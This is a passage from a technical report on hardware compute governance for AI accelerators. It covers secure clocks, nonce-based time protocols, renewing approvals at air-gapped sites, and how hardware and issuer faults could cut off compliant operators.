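| Fresh nonce | Whether the issuer has replied since the request | The device has to send a new request | The connection fails, or the device has no way to time the gap between replies |

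Only the battery-backed clock keeps counting while the machine is off, so it is the natural choice for approvals with fixed end dates. It may add little cost, because Petrie and Aarne suggest a battery for enclosures that respond to tampering, so that the sensors keep working without outside power, and the same battery could run the clock. The battery should be inside the enclosure, where the operator can't remove it. If it runs out, the clock and the sensors both stop, so the guard processor should treat both the clock and the enclosure as possibly compromised.

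A cycle counter is simpler because it only counts ticks from a fixed-speed oscillator. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes one on RISC-V, an open processor design that would suit a guard processor. It counts ticks since the last restart, and any firmware with the highest level of privilege can change it. The issuer would therefore have to trust all firmware that runs at that level on the guard processor. If the counter follows the accelerator's main clock instead of a fixed oscillator, its speed changes with the operator's settings. For example, slowing the chip from 1.7 to 1 gigahertz would stretch Petrie's 6.8-day licence to 11.6 days.

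By design, a usage allowance runs down with use rather than with calendar time. Petrie chose clock cycles for his firmware design because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use. An operator can therefore save up cycles by leaving a chip idle. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports, which would reveal the saved allowance but wouldn't make it expire.

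The operator might also tamper with the meter. Petrie notes that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, which the firmware could compare. If they disagreed, the chip would discard the rest of its current licence. This penalty is sensible for tampering, but it would be harsh if the clocks disagreed because of a faulty part.

Link keys would need a slightly different meter, because the guard processor treats the accelerator as a black box and can't reliably count its operations. It could instead count the bytes that pass through the interlock. At the H100's full outgoing NVLink speed of 450 gigabytes a second, a day's allowance would be about 39 petabytes. But bytes are a poor substitute for time, because an operator could make the allowance last longer by reorganising the work to send less data.

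#### Keeping the count through a power cut

Petrie's basic firmware design loses the rest of a partly used licence when the power is cut. To keep it, a chip would need memory that the chip can rewrite but the operator can't. Signing the stored record isn't enough, because an operator could copy the memory, use up the licence and then restore the old copy.

With secure memory, the guard processor could deduct each hour before using it. A defiant operator would then gain no time by cutting the power, though a compliant one could lose up to an hour in a power cut. Over five years this takes about 44,000 writes, which may be too many for a single cell of flash memory, so the chip would have to spread them over several cells.

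The TPM 2.0 specification describes a clock that counts milliseconds while the chip has power. The chip saves the count at least every 70 minutes or so. After a sudden power cut, the clock can restart from the last saved value and repeat some of the time it had already counted. The TPM marks its readings as unsafe until they have passed any value it might have reported before.

The specification also lets software set the clock forwards but not backwards. Signed reports from the TPM include the clock reading and a count of resets, so an issuer could spot a machine that restarted suspiciously often. But the clock still doesn't count time spent switched off, and clearing the TPM returns it to zero. A guard processor could use the same one-way clock and reset count, but it should deduct time in advance and have no command that clears the clock.

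#### What a fresh nonce adds

A signed reply that contains a fresh nonce must have been created after the request. Petrie suggests relying on this for chips without secure memory, which would request new authorisation at every startup.

If an approval is valid for seven days from the issuer's reply, something on the device has to measure those seven days, because the nonce can't be used to work out when the next request is due. A cycle counter can do this quite well if the guard processor also erases its keys at every power cut. Switching the machine off then ends the approval early, so the operator can't extend the term that way. However, every restart requires a reply from the issuer, which is awkward for a site with a poor connection.

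An issuer could use one signature for many accelerators, even if each has its own nonce, by adopting a method from a time protocol called Roughtime. A Roughtime server arranges many requests in a hash tree and signs only the root. Each client receives the signature and the few hashes that connect its own request to the root. A batch of a million requests needs a tree 20 levels deep, so each reply contains 640 bytes of hashes. The issuer would still have to send a reply to each guard processor.

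### Why a signed time may be old

Suppose the issuer broadcasts a signed message that gives the time as noon on 1 March. The signature shows that the issuer wrote the message, so if the issuer is honest, it must now be at least noon on 1 March. But it could be April, because the operator may have held the message for a month. To decide whether an approval has expired, the guard processor needs an upper limit on the current time, which the broadcast doesn't provide.

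A nonce and a stopwatch provide the limit. The guard processor notes when it sends the request and when the reply arrives. The server must have signed the reply somewhere in between. If the server also states how inaccurate its own clock might be, the true time on arrival lies between:

earliest = signed time − server's possible error

latest = signed time + server's possible error + measured round trip

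If the signed time may be off by up to three seconds and the round trip takes two seconds, the true time when the reply arrives is between three seconds before and five seconds after the signed time. If the operator holds the reply for six hours, the measured round trip grows by six hours. The guard processor can then reject the reply or accept that the true time may be up to about six hours later than the signed time.

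The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which sets the clocks of most computers, would handle deliberate delays badly. It assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, so it uses the middle of the possible range. If a client with a correct clock accepted a reply that was six hours late, it would set its clock back by three hours, and the approval would expire later, as a defiant operator wants. A guard processor would do better to use the latest possible time, so that delaying messages could only shorten the approval.

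The guard processor times the round trip with the same clock the operator may have tampered with, but this hardly matters for short delays. If the limit is ten seconds and the clock runs at half speed, a reply could be 20 seconds old. It would be more serious if the operator could freeze the whole guard processor between the request and the reply, because the processor would then count no time. The designer could add a second oscillator that detects when the first one stops, and the guard processor should then discard any nonce still waiting for an answer.

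A government committee can't sign anything in ten seconds, so the issuer needs to keep time replies separate from approvals. Officials could take several days to sign an approval with a fixed end date, while automated servers answer requests for the time. But the servers' keys then need as much protection as the approval keys, because someone who stole the servers' keys could keep sending a guard processor times before the end date of its last approval, so that the approval never expired.

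### What the internet's time protocols offer

Basic NTP has no strong protection against forged replies. Network Time Security (NTS), which Franke, Sibold and colleagues specify in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, adds this protection in two steps. The client first makes a secure connection to agree on keys, the way a browser connects to a website, and then uses those keys to authenticate the time messages. With NTS, an operator can no longer invent or alter a reply, but can still delay one.

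NTS also has a circular problem at start-up. The client has to check the start and end dates on the server's certificate, which it can't do without already knowing roughly what time it is. A guard processor with a dead battery would have this problem.

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) is the current specification of a protocol designed for clients that don't know the time. The client stores the long-term public keys of several servers, so it can check a reply without first trusting a website certificate whose validity depends on the date. It sends a nonce, and the signed reply includes a time and a margin of error. The client rejects replies that take too long, but each implementation can choose its own limit. The IESG, which approves internet standards, has approved the specification as experimental.

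The most useful part for link keys is the check for dishonest servers. A client needs at least three working servers run by different parties. It queries them one after another and derives each new nonce from the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. Suppose the first server gives the time as 12:00:10 and the second as 12:00:01, each accurate to within three seconds. If both were right, the first reply was made at 12:00:07 or later and the second at 12:00:04 or earlier, but the second reply came after the first. At least one server must be wrong, and the client has signed evidence of it.

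If the servers had answered in the opposite order, a slow network could explain the same two times, so the client goes through the whole list twice. In an agreement between states, each state could run a server, and none could secretly slow down or speed up the others' accelerators. The guard processor should require replies from servers run by several different states. Otherwise the operator could block the honest servers' replies and let through only those from a server whose key it had stolen.

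Ladd and Dansarie also give a formula for how the uncertainty grows after a measurement:

possible error = initial error + elapsed time × maximum drift

A clock with an initial error of five seconds and drift of 20 ppm could be off by up to 6.7 seconds after a day and about 160 seconds after 90 days. A guard processor that checks the time daily can therefore detect quite small changes in its clock.

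Roughtime signs its replies with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and Ladd and Dansarie say that this version won't remain secure once quantum computers arrive. The doubts about elliptic curves raised in December 2026 are another reason not to build Ed25519 into hardware. A designer could keep Roughtime's message format and sign the replies with the same post-quantum algorithms as the approvals.

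### Experiments with clocks in secure processors

Several recent experiments have tested what happens when a computer's owner attacks its clock. They use enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents the operating system can't read or change. But an enclave usually has to get the time from outside.

*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposes keeping time with a group of enclaves. Each enclave follows its processor's tick counter. After an interruption, during which the operating system could have changed the counter, the enclave requests the time from the others and adopts any answer later than its own. It contacts an outside time server only if none of the others can answer. The paper describes the resulting times as trusted, with a bounded error.

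The original paper did not test the protocol under attack, so Bettinger and colleagues built their own version. They ran three enclaves and a time server on one 32-core machine. Even without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 14 minutes over 90 days. They then delayed some of one enclave's messages by 100 milliseconds while that enclave was measuring its clock's speed. Depending on which messages they delayed, the clock lost 91 milliseconds or gained 113 milliseconds every second.

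If a guard processor's clock had these errors, a 90-day approval would last 99 days in the first case and 81 in the second. The two honest enclaves always adopted the latest time on offer, so they began jumping forwards to match the fast clock, by about 35 milliseconds at first.

In *TriHaRd*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) tried to fix these weaknesses. Their enclaves measure clock speed over a much longer period, such as 100 seconds, and make only small corrections. They compare clocks but never copy a time from another enclave. Each enclave must repeat the comparison at least every 1.5 seconds or so, and can supply the time only if enough of the others agree with it.

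Without an attack, the three clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the correct time on one machine, and within a millisecond on separate cloud machines. The team then slowed one enclave's clock on the single machine and tried to hide the delay by moving the clock forwards before each check. The error stayed below 130 microseconds, and the attacked enclave could provide timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the enclaves that weren't attacked. Clocks that ran fast always failed the checks once their error exceeded the limit.

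This is a big improvement, but TriHaRd only works if the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. With link keys, the operator controls all the machines in its data centre and could interfere with every clock in the same way. Comparing the 72 clocks in a rack would still be a good way to find a faulty one. To detect deliberate interference, the guard processors also need to compare their time with a clock that the operator doesn't control.

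The drop to 60% also deters an attacker only if the missing time causes a problem. Bettinger and colleagues assume that attackers want to keep the time service running so that nobody notices them. An operator would also want to keep it running if the links closed whenever the guard processor couldn't confirm the time, but not if they stayed open.

All these experiments concern attacks through software or the network. Newer Intel and AMD processors can also protect a whole virtual machine's tick counter from the software that manages the machine. Neither the experiments nor this protection addresses someone with physical access to the crystal, so a clock used for link keys can only be as secure as the enclosure around it.

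### What to do when the clock is in doubt

A guard processor's clocks will sometimes disagree, or it will restart without a working clock. No published procedure covers link keys in this situation, but most of the steps can be adapted from systems with similar problems. The one-day and one-minute limits below are illustrative.

1. Store the latest time that a valid signature has established, and never go back beyond it. Approvals, firmware updates and time replies all contain dates that can raise this minimum.
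2. Compare the battery-backed clock, the cycle counter and the last time reply. Two crystals that are each accurate to 100 ppm can move apart by 17 seconds a day. If the guard processor got a reply yesterday and the clocks now differ by more than a minute, something is wrong.
3. If they disagree, trust the one that leaves the least time, and reduce the remaining term to one day if it is longer than that. Record the new end in secure memory so that a restart can't begin another day.
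4. Send fresh nonces to at least three time servers. If the replies are prompt and consistent, set the clock to the latest time that they allow and restore the approval's original end date.
5. If no valid replies arrive within the day, close the links, with the usual warning so that the operator can save its work.

*Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) describes a check similar to the first two steps, for a device that issues certificates on a fixed schedule. When the device is switched back on, it estimates the time from its latest certificate and compares the estimate with the system clock. It waits for the clock to finish synchronising before comparing them, because the clock may be behind at first. The paper also considers an administrator who accepts a wrong time by mistake. With link keys, the administrator works for the operator and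 might do this on purpose, so only signed replies should determine which time is correct.

The rule against going backwards applies to the stored minimum, not the running clock. If a failing crystal has put the clock two days ahead, a fresh reply can safely set it back. But if a time server signs a date in 2035 by mistake, the minimum is wrong, and every approval will look expired. A single signature shouldn't be able to raise the minimum by more than, say, the length of one approval. The issuer also needs a way to correct the minimum with signatures from several parties, especially since one bad message could affect every accelerator that receives it.

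### Whether to close the links

The strictest policy is to close the links as soon as there is any doubt about the time. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (Nagare, Sabbineni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar policy for streaming-TV devices, which store a signed permission for up to 24 hours. If the clock has changed significantly when the device starts up, the device ignores the stored permission and contacts the server. In a test with 1,000 automated attacks that reused old permissions or changed the clock, the system detected all the reused permissions, but the paper doesn't give a separate result for the clock attacks.

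The rule makes good sense for a device that has just started. An accelerator that has lost power isn't running anything, so keeping its links closed for a few more seconds causes almost no disruption if the connection works. The guard processor also can't determine how long it was off if its battery died. Allowing even one day of operation would let someone start up a smuggled accelerator years after its approval ended.

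Closing the links on an accelerator in the middle of a job is harder to justify. By a rough estimate, the extra interruptions would be tolerable if clocks fail independently. Suppose 1% of guard-processor clocks develop a fault each year, which is only a guess. A training run on 16,000 accelerators would then have 160 clock faults a year, or one every 2.3 days. Meta's Llama 3 run, on the same number of accelerators, already had 8.6 interruptions a day for other reasons, so closing the links at every clock fault would increase interruptions by about 5%.

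On the other hand, a day's delay gives a defiant operator at most one day beyond the proper end date, because the guard processor was running when the doubt arose and so has a recent record of the time. A day is short compared with a 90-day approval, but far too long for a site that depends on one-hour passes from the issuer. The limit there should be an hour at most.

| What the guard processor finds | Likely cause | What happens to the links |
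|---|---|---|
| Clocks differ by less than a minute | Ordinary drift | Stay open; the next time reply corrects the clock |
| Clocks differ by more than a minute during operation | A failing part or interference | Stay open for up to a day while the guard processor requests the time |
| The clock is missing or behind the stored minimum after a restart | A dead battery or interference | Stay closed until valid time replies arrive |
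| The clock fails and the enclosure reports a breach | Probably an attack | Close at once, and the enclosure's tamper response takes over |

A day is usually long enough to get a time reply, because the exchange is automatic and needs only a few seconds of contact. A compliant operator with a working connection might not notice the fault. But if repeated faults had no further consequences, an operator could keep testing ways to disturb the clock. The guard processor could therefore report each fault to the issuer, and after the third in a year, for example, the issuer could refuse further approvals until someone had inspected or replaced the device.

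## Renewing approval at sites with no network connection

Some legitimate sites have no outside network connection, so they can't query a time server or send a renewal request. They need another way to receive new approvals before the current ones expire.

### Why some sites disconnect

Attackers who know of an unpatched software flaw can break into nearly any device connected to the internet, and AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026). Organisations that handle classified information therefore air-gap some computers, meaning that no network connects them to the outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for the same protection for the most valuable AI models. It also sets a hard limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights within the isolated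 network, so that copying the weights out would take a thief far too long.

A ship or a polar research station may be offline only because it has no reliable connection. Its operator probably wouldn't mind sending out a short message, but the operator of a classified site may forbid it.

An approval can reach any of these places because it is only a small signed file. For a rack of 72 accelerators, it might contain a 32-byte identity and a 1,568-byte public key for each one, plus an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature:

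72 × (32 + 1,568) + 4,627 + 29,792 ≈ 150,000 bytes

The file is smaller than most photos. It includes the public keys so that the guard processors can form a cluster without contacting an outside governance system. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA already supports a local table of this kind for checking its devices' identities behind an air gap. Nobody has to trust the person who carries the file, because any change to it would invalidate the signatures.

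### The renewal procedure

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that licensing can work behind an air gap if people handle the check-ins and carry the licences on physical media. Petrie outlines how a site would apply for a licence. The other steps below combine parts of several proposals.

1. Staff record the identity and public key of every accelerator. They should include any spares, because otherwise they couldn't use a replacement until the next exchange.
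2. They send the list to the issuer by email or through a web portal, using a separate machine outside the isolated network. Petrie suggests that the issuer could also ask about the owner, purpose and location. A classified site may object, since even the list reveals how many accelerators it has.
3. The issuer checks the application and signs the approvals.
4. Staff bring the file to the site and screen it. The SL5 standard requires this for all outside data, in an isolated staging area. An approval is easy to screen because it has a fixed format, and the staging computer can reject any file without a valid signature.
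5. The host passes the approval to the guard processors, which check it again before they extend or replace any keys.
6. Each guard processor signs a usage report, which limits stockpiling as it does at connected sites. Staff take the reports out at the next exchange.

Companies already renew some software licences in a similar way. One example is Broadcom's VMware Cloud Foundation, which runs virtual machines in private data centres. According to Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition*, a customer running it offline generates a usage file, uploads it from a machine with internet access and downloads a new licence file. Each exchange renews the licence for 180 days, or until the contract ends if that is sooner. Broadcom warns that if the customer misses the deadline, the servers lose their connection to the management software and the customer can't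 start any workloads.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a similar option for collecting evidence from AI chips, in which the chips periodically hand over certificates and lose some of their functions if they don't get confirmation of receipt in time. At an isolated site, the confirmation could arrive with the next approval.

Broadcom's *VCF 9.0 Licensing* describes a private licence file for customers that can't let any data leave their sites, which they can install without sending anything back. The software then enforces neither the reporting rule nor the expiry date. Broadcom relies on the contract, which still requires the customer to stop using the software when the subscription ends. An issuer of link-key approvals couldn't rely on a contract with an operator it distrusts. But it could excuse a site from reporting and still enforce an end date, because the guard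 processor can detect that an approval has expired without sending a message out.

### Getting the file across the gap

An approval can reach the edge of a site by email, web portal, satellite link or courier. It must then cross the air gap either on a storage device that someone carries in or through a data diode, which is hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction.

| Channel | How far it reaches | Can it carry a reply? | Main weakness |
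|---|---|---|---|
| Email or web portal on a separate machine | Edge of the site | Yes | Someone still has to move the file across the gap |
| Satellite | Edge of the site, or all the way at a remote site with no security ban | Yes | The SL5 standard bans wireless devices wherever protected data may be |
| Carried storage | All the way | Yes, if the site lets storage out | Slow, and can bring malware in or take secrets out |
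| Data diode | Across the gap | No | The sender never learns whether the file arrived |

A firewall cannot replace a diode, because an attacker who breaks into the firewall can change its rules. Story and den Besten built a diode from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter. They taped over the transmitting port on the receiving side so that no light could travel back. Their diode cost about $70, while commercial ones can cost over $100,000.

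Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, to make frequent renewals less of a burden. Approvals could arrive automatically, and no data could leave by the same path.

The receiver can't ask for a lost packet again, so the sender has to repeat itself. When Story and den Besten tested netcat, a common program for sending data, only 93.89% of its transfers succeeded. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, three in a row would all fail about once in 4,400 times:

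(1 − 0.9389)³ ≈ 0.00023

Losses often came in clusters, so leaving about an hour between attempts would be sensible. Properly configured software was much more reliable, and an approval needs only a few hundred packets.

The diode also has to let data into the site to deliver approvals. A diode that protects secrets does this, since it lets data in but not out. Power plant operators who are mainly worried about sabotage may want one that only lets data out, which could carry evidence of use but not approvals. Adding a second diode in the other direction would let approvals in, but it would also remove the protection against sabotage.

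The SL5 standard prohibits external network connections, so a strict reading might rule out even an inbound data diode from the internet. In that case, the approval could enter the site by the same screened route as training data.

### A trusted clock or a message out

An approval with an end date suits an inbound diode, because the guard processor only has to compare the date with its own clock. Enforcing the end date then depends on that clock, and if it fails, the site can't safely reset it because the diode prevents it from sending a fresh nonce to a time server.

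If, as before, 1% of clocks fail each year, a rack of 72 accelerators would average about 0.18 clock faults in 90 days, so the site would have roughly a one-in-six chance of losing at least one accelerator until the next exchange.

If each approval is tied to a fresh nonce, the hardware only has to measure elapsed time, but the nonce has to leave the site. Petrie estimates that his design would send out about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that operators of air-gapped data centres may worry about leaks. A rack of 72 accelerators, with one guard processor each and 16 bytes per nonce, would send about 1.2 kilobytes.

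The risk of letting nonces out of a site depends on what the site is protecting. A nonce is random, so an inspector can't tell it from an encrypted piece of secret data. At two bytes per parameter, a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, and leaking it at 10 kilobytes a day would take about 220,000 years. An encryption key, however, is only 32 bytes long and could be leaked in one exchange. A site that protects only model weights could therefore allow nonces out, while a site with valuable keys or classified text probably couldn't.

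A serial number can't hide anything, because an inspector can predict it, but it doesn't prove that an approval is recent.

### Three compromises

#### Prepaid approvals with start dates

An issuer can sign a series of approvals in advance, each with its own start and end date. The internet's domain name system already does this. Verisign maintains the system's top-level directory, and the international body ICANN signs the directory's keys for three months at a time. Each batch covers nine periods that start ten days apart, and each signature lasts 21 days, so it is still valid when the next two periods begin. Here the signing equipment is the part that stays offline, and a USB stick carries files to and from it.

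The ceremony also includes a simple check that the file has not been swapped. A Verisign representative reads out the file's fingerprint as 32 words, and the others present compare them with the words on the screen. Staff at an isolated site could do the same check over the telephone.

Splitting a long approval into nine short ones doesn't help the issuer if the operator receives all nine at once. It does help a little against theft, because someone who stole an accelerator without the later files could use it for at most 21 days.

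The issuer keeps more control if it holds back the later approvals. In April 2020, when the pandemic threatened future ceremonies, ICANN signed nine months of keys instead of three. It still released them three months at a time to limit the risk from long-lived signatures (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). ICANN handed over the last batch on 16 November, nearly seven months after signing it (Pavez, 2020).

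A courier could deliver all of an isolated site's approvals in advance in encrypted form, and the issuer could release the key to each one when it is due. This variation doesn't seem to appear in any published proposal. A 128-bit key can be written as 16 words from the list Verisign uses, few enough to read out over the telephone or radio. The issuer can stop the site by withholding the words, and the site never has to send anything out.

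#### Nonces exported in batches

Before isolation begins, each guard processor could generate 13 nonces and keep them in protected memory. The issuer would answer each nonce with an approval for one week of operation, and the guard processor would accept the approvals one at a time. The rack's 936 nonces total about 15 kilobytes, which the site has to inspect only once.

If a courier collects the nonces on one visit and brings the answers on the next, 90 days later, each answer shows only that the issuer signed it at some point in those 90 days. If the timer stops when the power is off, an operator could also spread 13 weeks of use over several years.

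#### A local issuing device

The issuer could install a small tamper-resistant device at the site and let it sign a limited number of short approvals. The guard processors accept its signature because the issuer has signed a certificate naming the device and the accelerators it may approve. The device can answer a fresh nonce within seconds without sending data outside the building. Broadcom's software is structured similarly, with a local management server that holds the purchased capacity and staff who assign it to other servers.

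The device is an attractive target because an attacker who extracted its signing key could ignore the budget and approve those accelerators indefinitely. The certificate therefore needs an end date, and the guard processors need calendar clocks to enforce it. This brings back some reliance on clocks, though an error of a day or two would do little harm.

### A 90-day deployment

Suppose a rack of 72 accelerators goes to an isolated site for 90 days. The courier is due back on day 90 but arrives on day 104. In the table, most of the dated approvals follow Verisign's pattern, so the ninth starts on day 80 and ends on day 101. One file of dated approvals covers the whole rack, while nonces require separate answers for each accelerator. The local device can sign 7,488 one-day approvals, enough to cover the rack for 104 days.

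| Method | Approvals needed | Longest operation the issuer can't stop | If the courier is two weeks late | After an unexpected restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dated approval | 1 | 90 days | Links closed for 14 days | Resumes if the clock kept running |
| Nine dated approvals, all usable | 9 | 101 days | Links closed for 3 days | Resumes if the clock kept running |
| Encrypted approvals, with keys read out when due | 9, plus 1 spare | 21 days | No effect | Resumes if the clock kept running |
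| Dated approvals through a diode | 9 by day 90, then one every 10 days | 21 days | No effect | Resumes if the clock kept running |
| One nonce per accelerator, answered before isolation | 72 | 90 days | Links closed for at least 14 days | Links closed until the issuer answers a new nonce |
| 13 nonces per accelerator | 936 | 91 days of running time | Links closed for 13 days | Loses up to a week of approved time |
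| Local issuing device | Up to 7,488, signed on site | 104 days | No effect | Resumes within seconds |
| Daily nonces by satellite, with seven-day approvals | 6,480 | 7 days | No effect | Resumes once the satellite link works |

The single nonce is the worst choice. If a power cut erased the approval on day 20, the rack would be idle for 84 days. Even then, the courier could only collect new nonces, take them to the issuer and bring back the answers on another trip.

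A site that uses a batch of nonces can carry spare answers. Eighteen answers per accelerator would cover the two extra weeks and three restarts, but an operator whose machines never restarted could use them to run for 126 days without a break. The local device has a milder version of this problem. Each restart can waste up to a day of its budget, so after ten restarts the rack might stop on day 94.

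A dated approval could last 104 days, which would protect the site from a late courier but also give a defiant operator 14 more days. The encrypted approvals and the diode avoid this trade-off, because the issuer can still decide what to release after the courier has left. Spare approvals give the operator no extra time if it can't decrypt them. But a two-week fault in the diode or the telephone line could close the links for up to three days, since only 11 days remain on the current approval when the next one is due.

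### What the issuer gives up

No method lets the issuer withdraw an approval that the operator can already use. If the operator broke the rules on day 1 and the courier arrived on day 104, the issuer would learn of it 103 days late. With the nine usable approvals or the batch of nonces, the issuer could have done nothing even if it had known earlier. With the local device, the issuer also hands over routine approval decisions and can refuse only by not refilling the budget.

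With the diode or the encrypted approvals, the issuer can stop the site within 21 days, but the site sends out no evidence that would give the issuer a reason to. The reason would have to come from an inspector, an informant or a change in policy. Only the satellite option also provides regular evidence, because the site can send out the guard processors' reports with the nonces.

Rule changes also reach these sites late. An approval signed on day 0 can't require firmware written on day 30, so a site with approvals issued in advance can keep running flawed firmware until those approvals expire. A data diode can deliver the new firmware together with an approval that requires it.

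These losses are tolerable for one rack, which in 104 days would complete about 2% of the training run for Llama 3's largest model. But the SL5 standard is meant for leading AI developers, whose isolated sites could be far larger. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take about 13 days, so even a 21-day limit would be too long. If the operator of such a site accepts a diode, the issuer could send a four-day approval every day. The site could then run unsupervised for at most four days, and there would still be three days to repair the diode if it failed.

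## How faults can cut off compliant operators

Stranding is the loss of accelerators whose operator complies with the rules. A broken part or a mistake at the issuer can have the same effect as a refusal to renew approval. The flexHEG design goals include infrequent false positives and little loss of hardware reliability, but Petrie and Aarne don't put a number on either.

Faults differ most in how many accelerators they reach at once:

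| Fault | Accelerators it reaches | Does trying again help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or damaged message | One | Yes | The next attempt |
| Failed guard processor | One, or all that share it | No | New hardware |
| Dead clock battery | One, at its next power cut | Yes, if time servers are within reach | A signed time, then a new battery |
| Issuer offline | All | Only once the issuer returns | Restart the issuer or use another |
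| Signing key lost | All that trust only that key | No | A backup key |
| Faulty update | All that installed it | No | Corrected firmware |
| Expired root certificate | All that rely on it | No | A new root certificate |
| Date error | All with the same software or time source | No | A signed correction |

### One lapse in a cluster of 100,000

Suppose that 100,000 accelerators have one-day approvals and that one renewal in a million fails:

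100,000 renewals/day × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.1 lapses/day

One accelerator then lapses about every ten days. This would matter little if each accelerator were doing separate work. But in synchronous training, the usual method for large models, an accelerator that closes its links leaves the others waiting for its data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member then has to restart from the last checkpoint and reconnect. At Meta this takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 GPUs. At that scale, one lapse could waste about 17,000 accelerator-hours, plus any work since the checkpoint.

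Ordinary hardware faults already do this far more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. That may be pessimistic, since their own job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. At the rate for Llama 3, it would be interrupted every 27 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first link failure within half an hour.

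On any of these figures, an extra interruption every ten days would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. It would take up about 0.07% of the cluster's time.

Developers are also making large jobs less fragile for their own reasons. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three, which would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. *SPARe* (2026) adds redundant work so that training can continue after failures, and reports a 40–50% gain in training time for a simulated cluster of 600,000 H100s. Either method should also limit the damage from a lapsed approval, although with replicas, one lapsed accelerator would still cause thousands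 of others to lose work.

An expired link key needs its own error message. Otherwise it looks like a broken network card to the rest of the job, and automated repair software might remove a healthy accelerator. Meta's diagnostic tool found the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused on purpose, but it has never had to recognise an expired key.

### What retries achieve

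A guard processor would normally try more than once before its approval ends. If each attempt fails one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the same 100,000 accelerators would have these results:

| Attempts before each daily approval ends | Chance that all fail | Lapses across the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a day |
| 2 | 1 in a million | One every ten days |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | One every 27 years |

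The last row is too optimistic, because failures are never completely independent. Suppose that one failed attempt in 1,000 has a cause that also makes every retry fail, such as a broken network port. The chance of a lapse then stays at about one in a million however many attempts the guard processor makes, and the cluster again has one lapse every ten days.

A failed guard processor is probably the most common such cause. If 1% fail each year, which is a guess, 100,000 accelerators would lose 1,000 guard processors a year, or 2.7 a day. This would increase interruptions by 3% to 10%, depending on which estimate of existing failures is right. It is 27 times the rate of cutoffs from missed messages, so a designer with limited time should improve the guard processor's reliability before the renewal protocol's.

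Some evidence suggests this will be difficult. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 855 days of errors on a university system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. The most vulnerable hardware component was the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the GPU that takes over control tasks from the host. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU in an error state and made jobs fail. Recovery required restarting the whole server, which in one case took 23 hours because other jobs had to finish first. Petrie and Aarne list the on-chip processors behind this component among existing parts that might serve as a guard. A purpose-built guard processor would do less and might fail less often, but nobody has measured one.

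Larger enclosures would mean fewer interruptions. With one guard processor for each rack of 72, the same 1% failure rate would cut off 1,000 accelerators a year, but in about 14 incidents. That suits synchronous training, which stops whether it loses one accelerator or 72. However, the guard processor in a sealed rack is hard to replace, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure. They suggest including spare accelerators, which would cover failed accelerators but not a failed guard processor shared by the whole rack.

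Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system would need 5–20% extra GPUs to cover failures at its measured availability of 99.5% per server. At 99.9%, it would need a quarter as many spares. If guard processors lowered availability from 99.9% to 99.5%, the operator would presumably have to buy four times as many spares.

### When every accelerator fails together

If the issuer goes offline, all 100,000 accelerators miss their renewals for the same reason. A second attempt fails because the first one did.

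Suppose approvals last five days and renew daily. If the issuer fails, each accelerator has between four and five days left, so none is cut off for the first four days. During the fifth day, approvals expire at more than one a second until the whole cluster is cut off. This outage cuts off as many accelerators as independent failures at 0.1 a day would in 2,700 years. The average rate of failed renewals is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a system could meet a target of one failure per million renewals every month for years and then lose the whole cluster in a day.

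Some faults arise separately but take effect at the same time. A dead clock battery does no harm while the machine has power, so dozens could go unnoticed. If the site then lost power, all the affected machines would restart without the correct time.

If the enclosure responds to a tamper alarm by destroying the chip, a false alarm could do permanent damage. The sensors that Petrie and Aarne suggest also measure voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes, so a failed cooling system could set them off in every rack at a site, and a power disturbance might too. One of the eight system-wide outages that Cui and colleagues list followed power fluctuations caused by a tornado. It would be safer to close the links on an ambiguous reading and destroy the chip only when the enclosure has been breached. However, an attacker who can imitate a cooling failure would then have longer to work before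 the chip is destroyed.

An outside attacker might want to strand compliant operators. Petrie considers two ways to do this, destroying the issuer's keys and cutting its communications. If approvals last five days, the attacker would have to block communications, including by satellite and courier, for at least four days. Stealing a signing key would be quicker. The thief could sign an approval that requires firmware version 999, which doesn't exist. If guard processors recorded that version as their new minimum, they would reject every genuine approval afterwards. They should therefore raise the stored minimum only after installing firmware that meets it. A defiant operator gains nothing from this rule, because genuine approvals still require the current version.

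### Expiry failures in other systems

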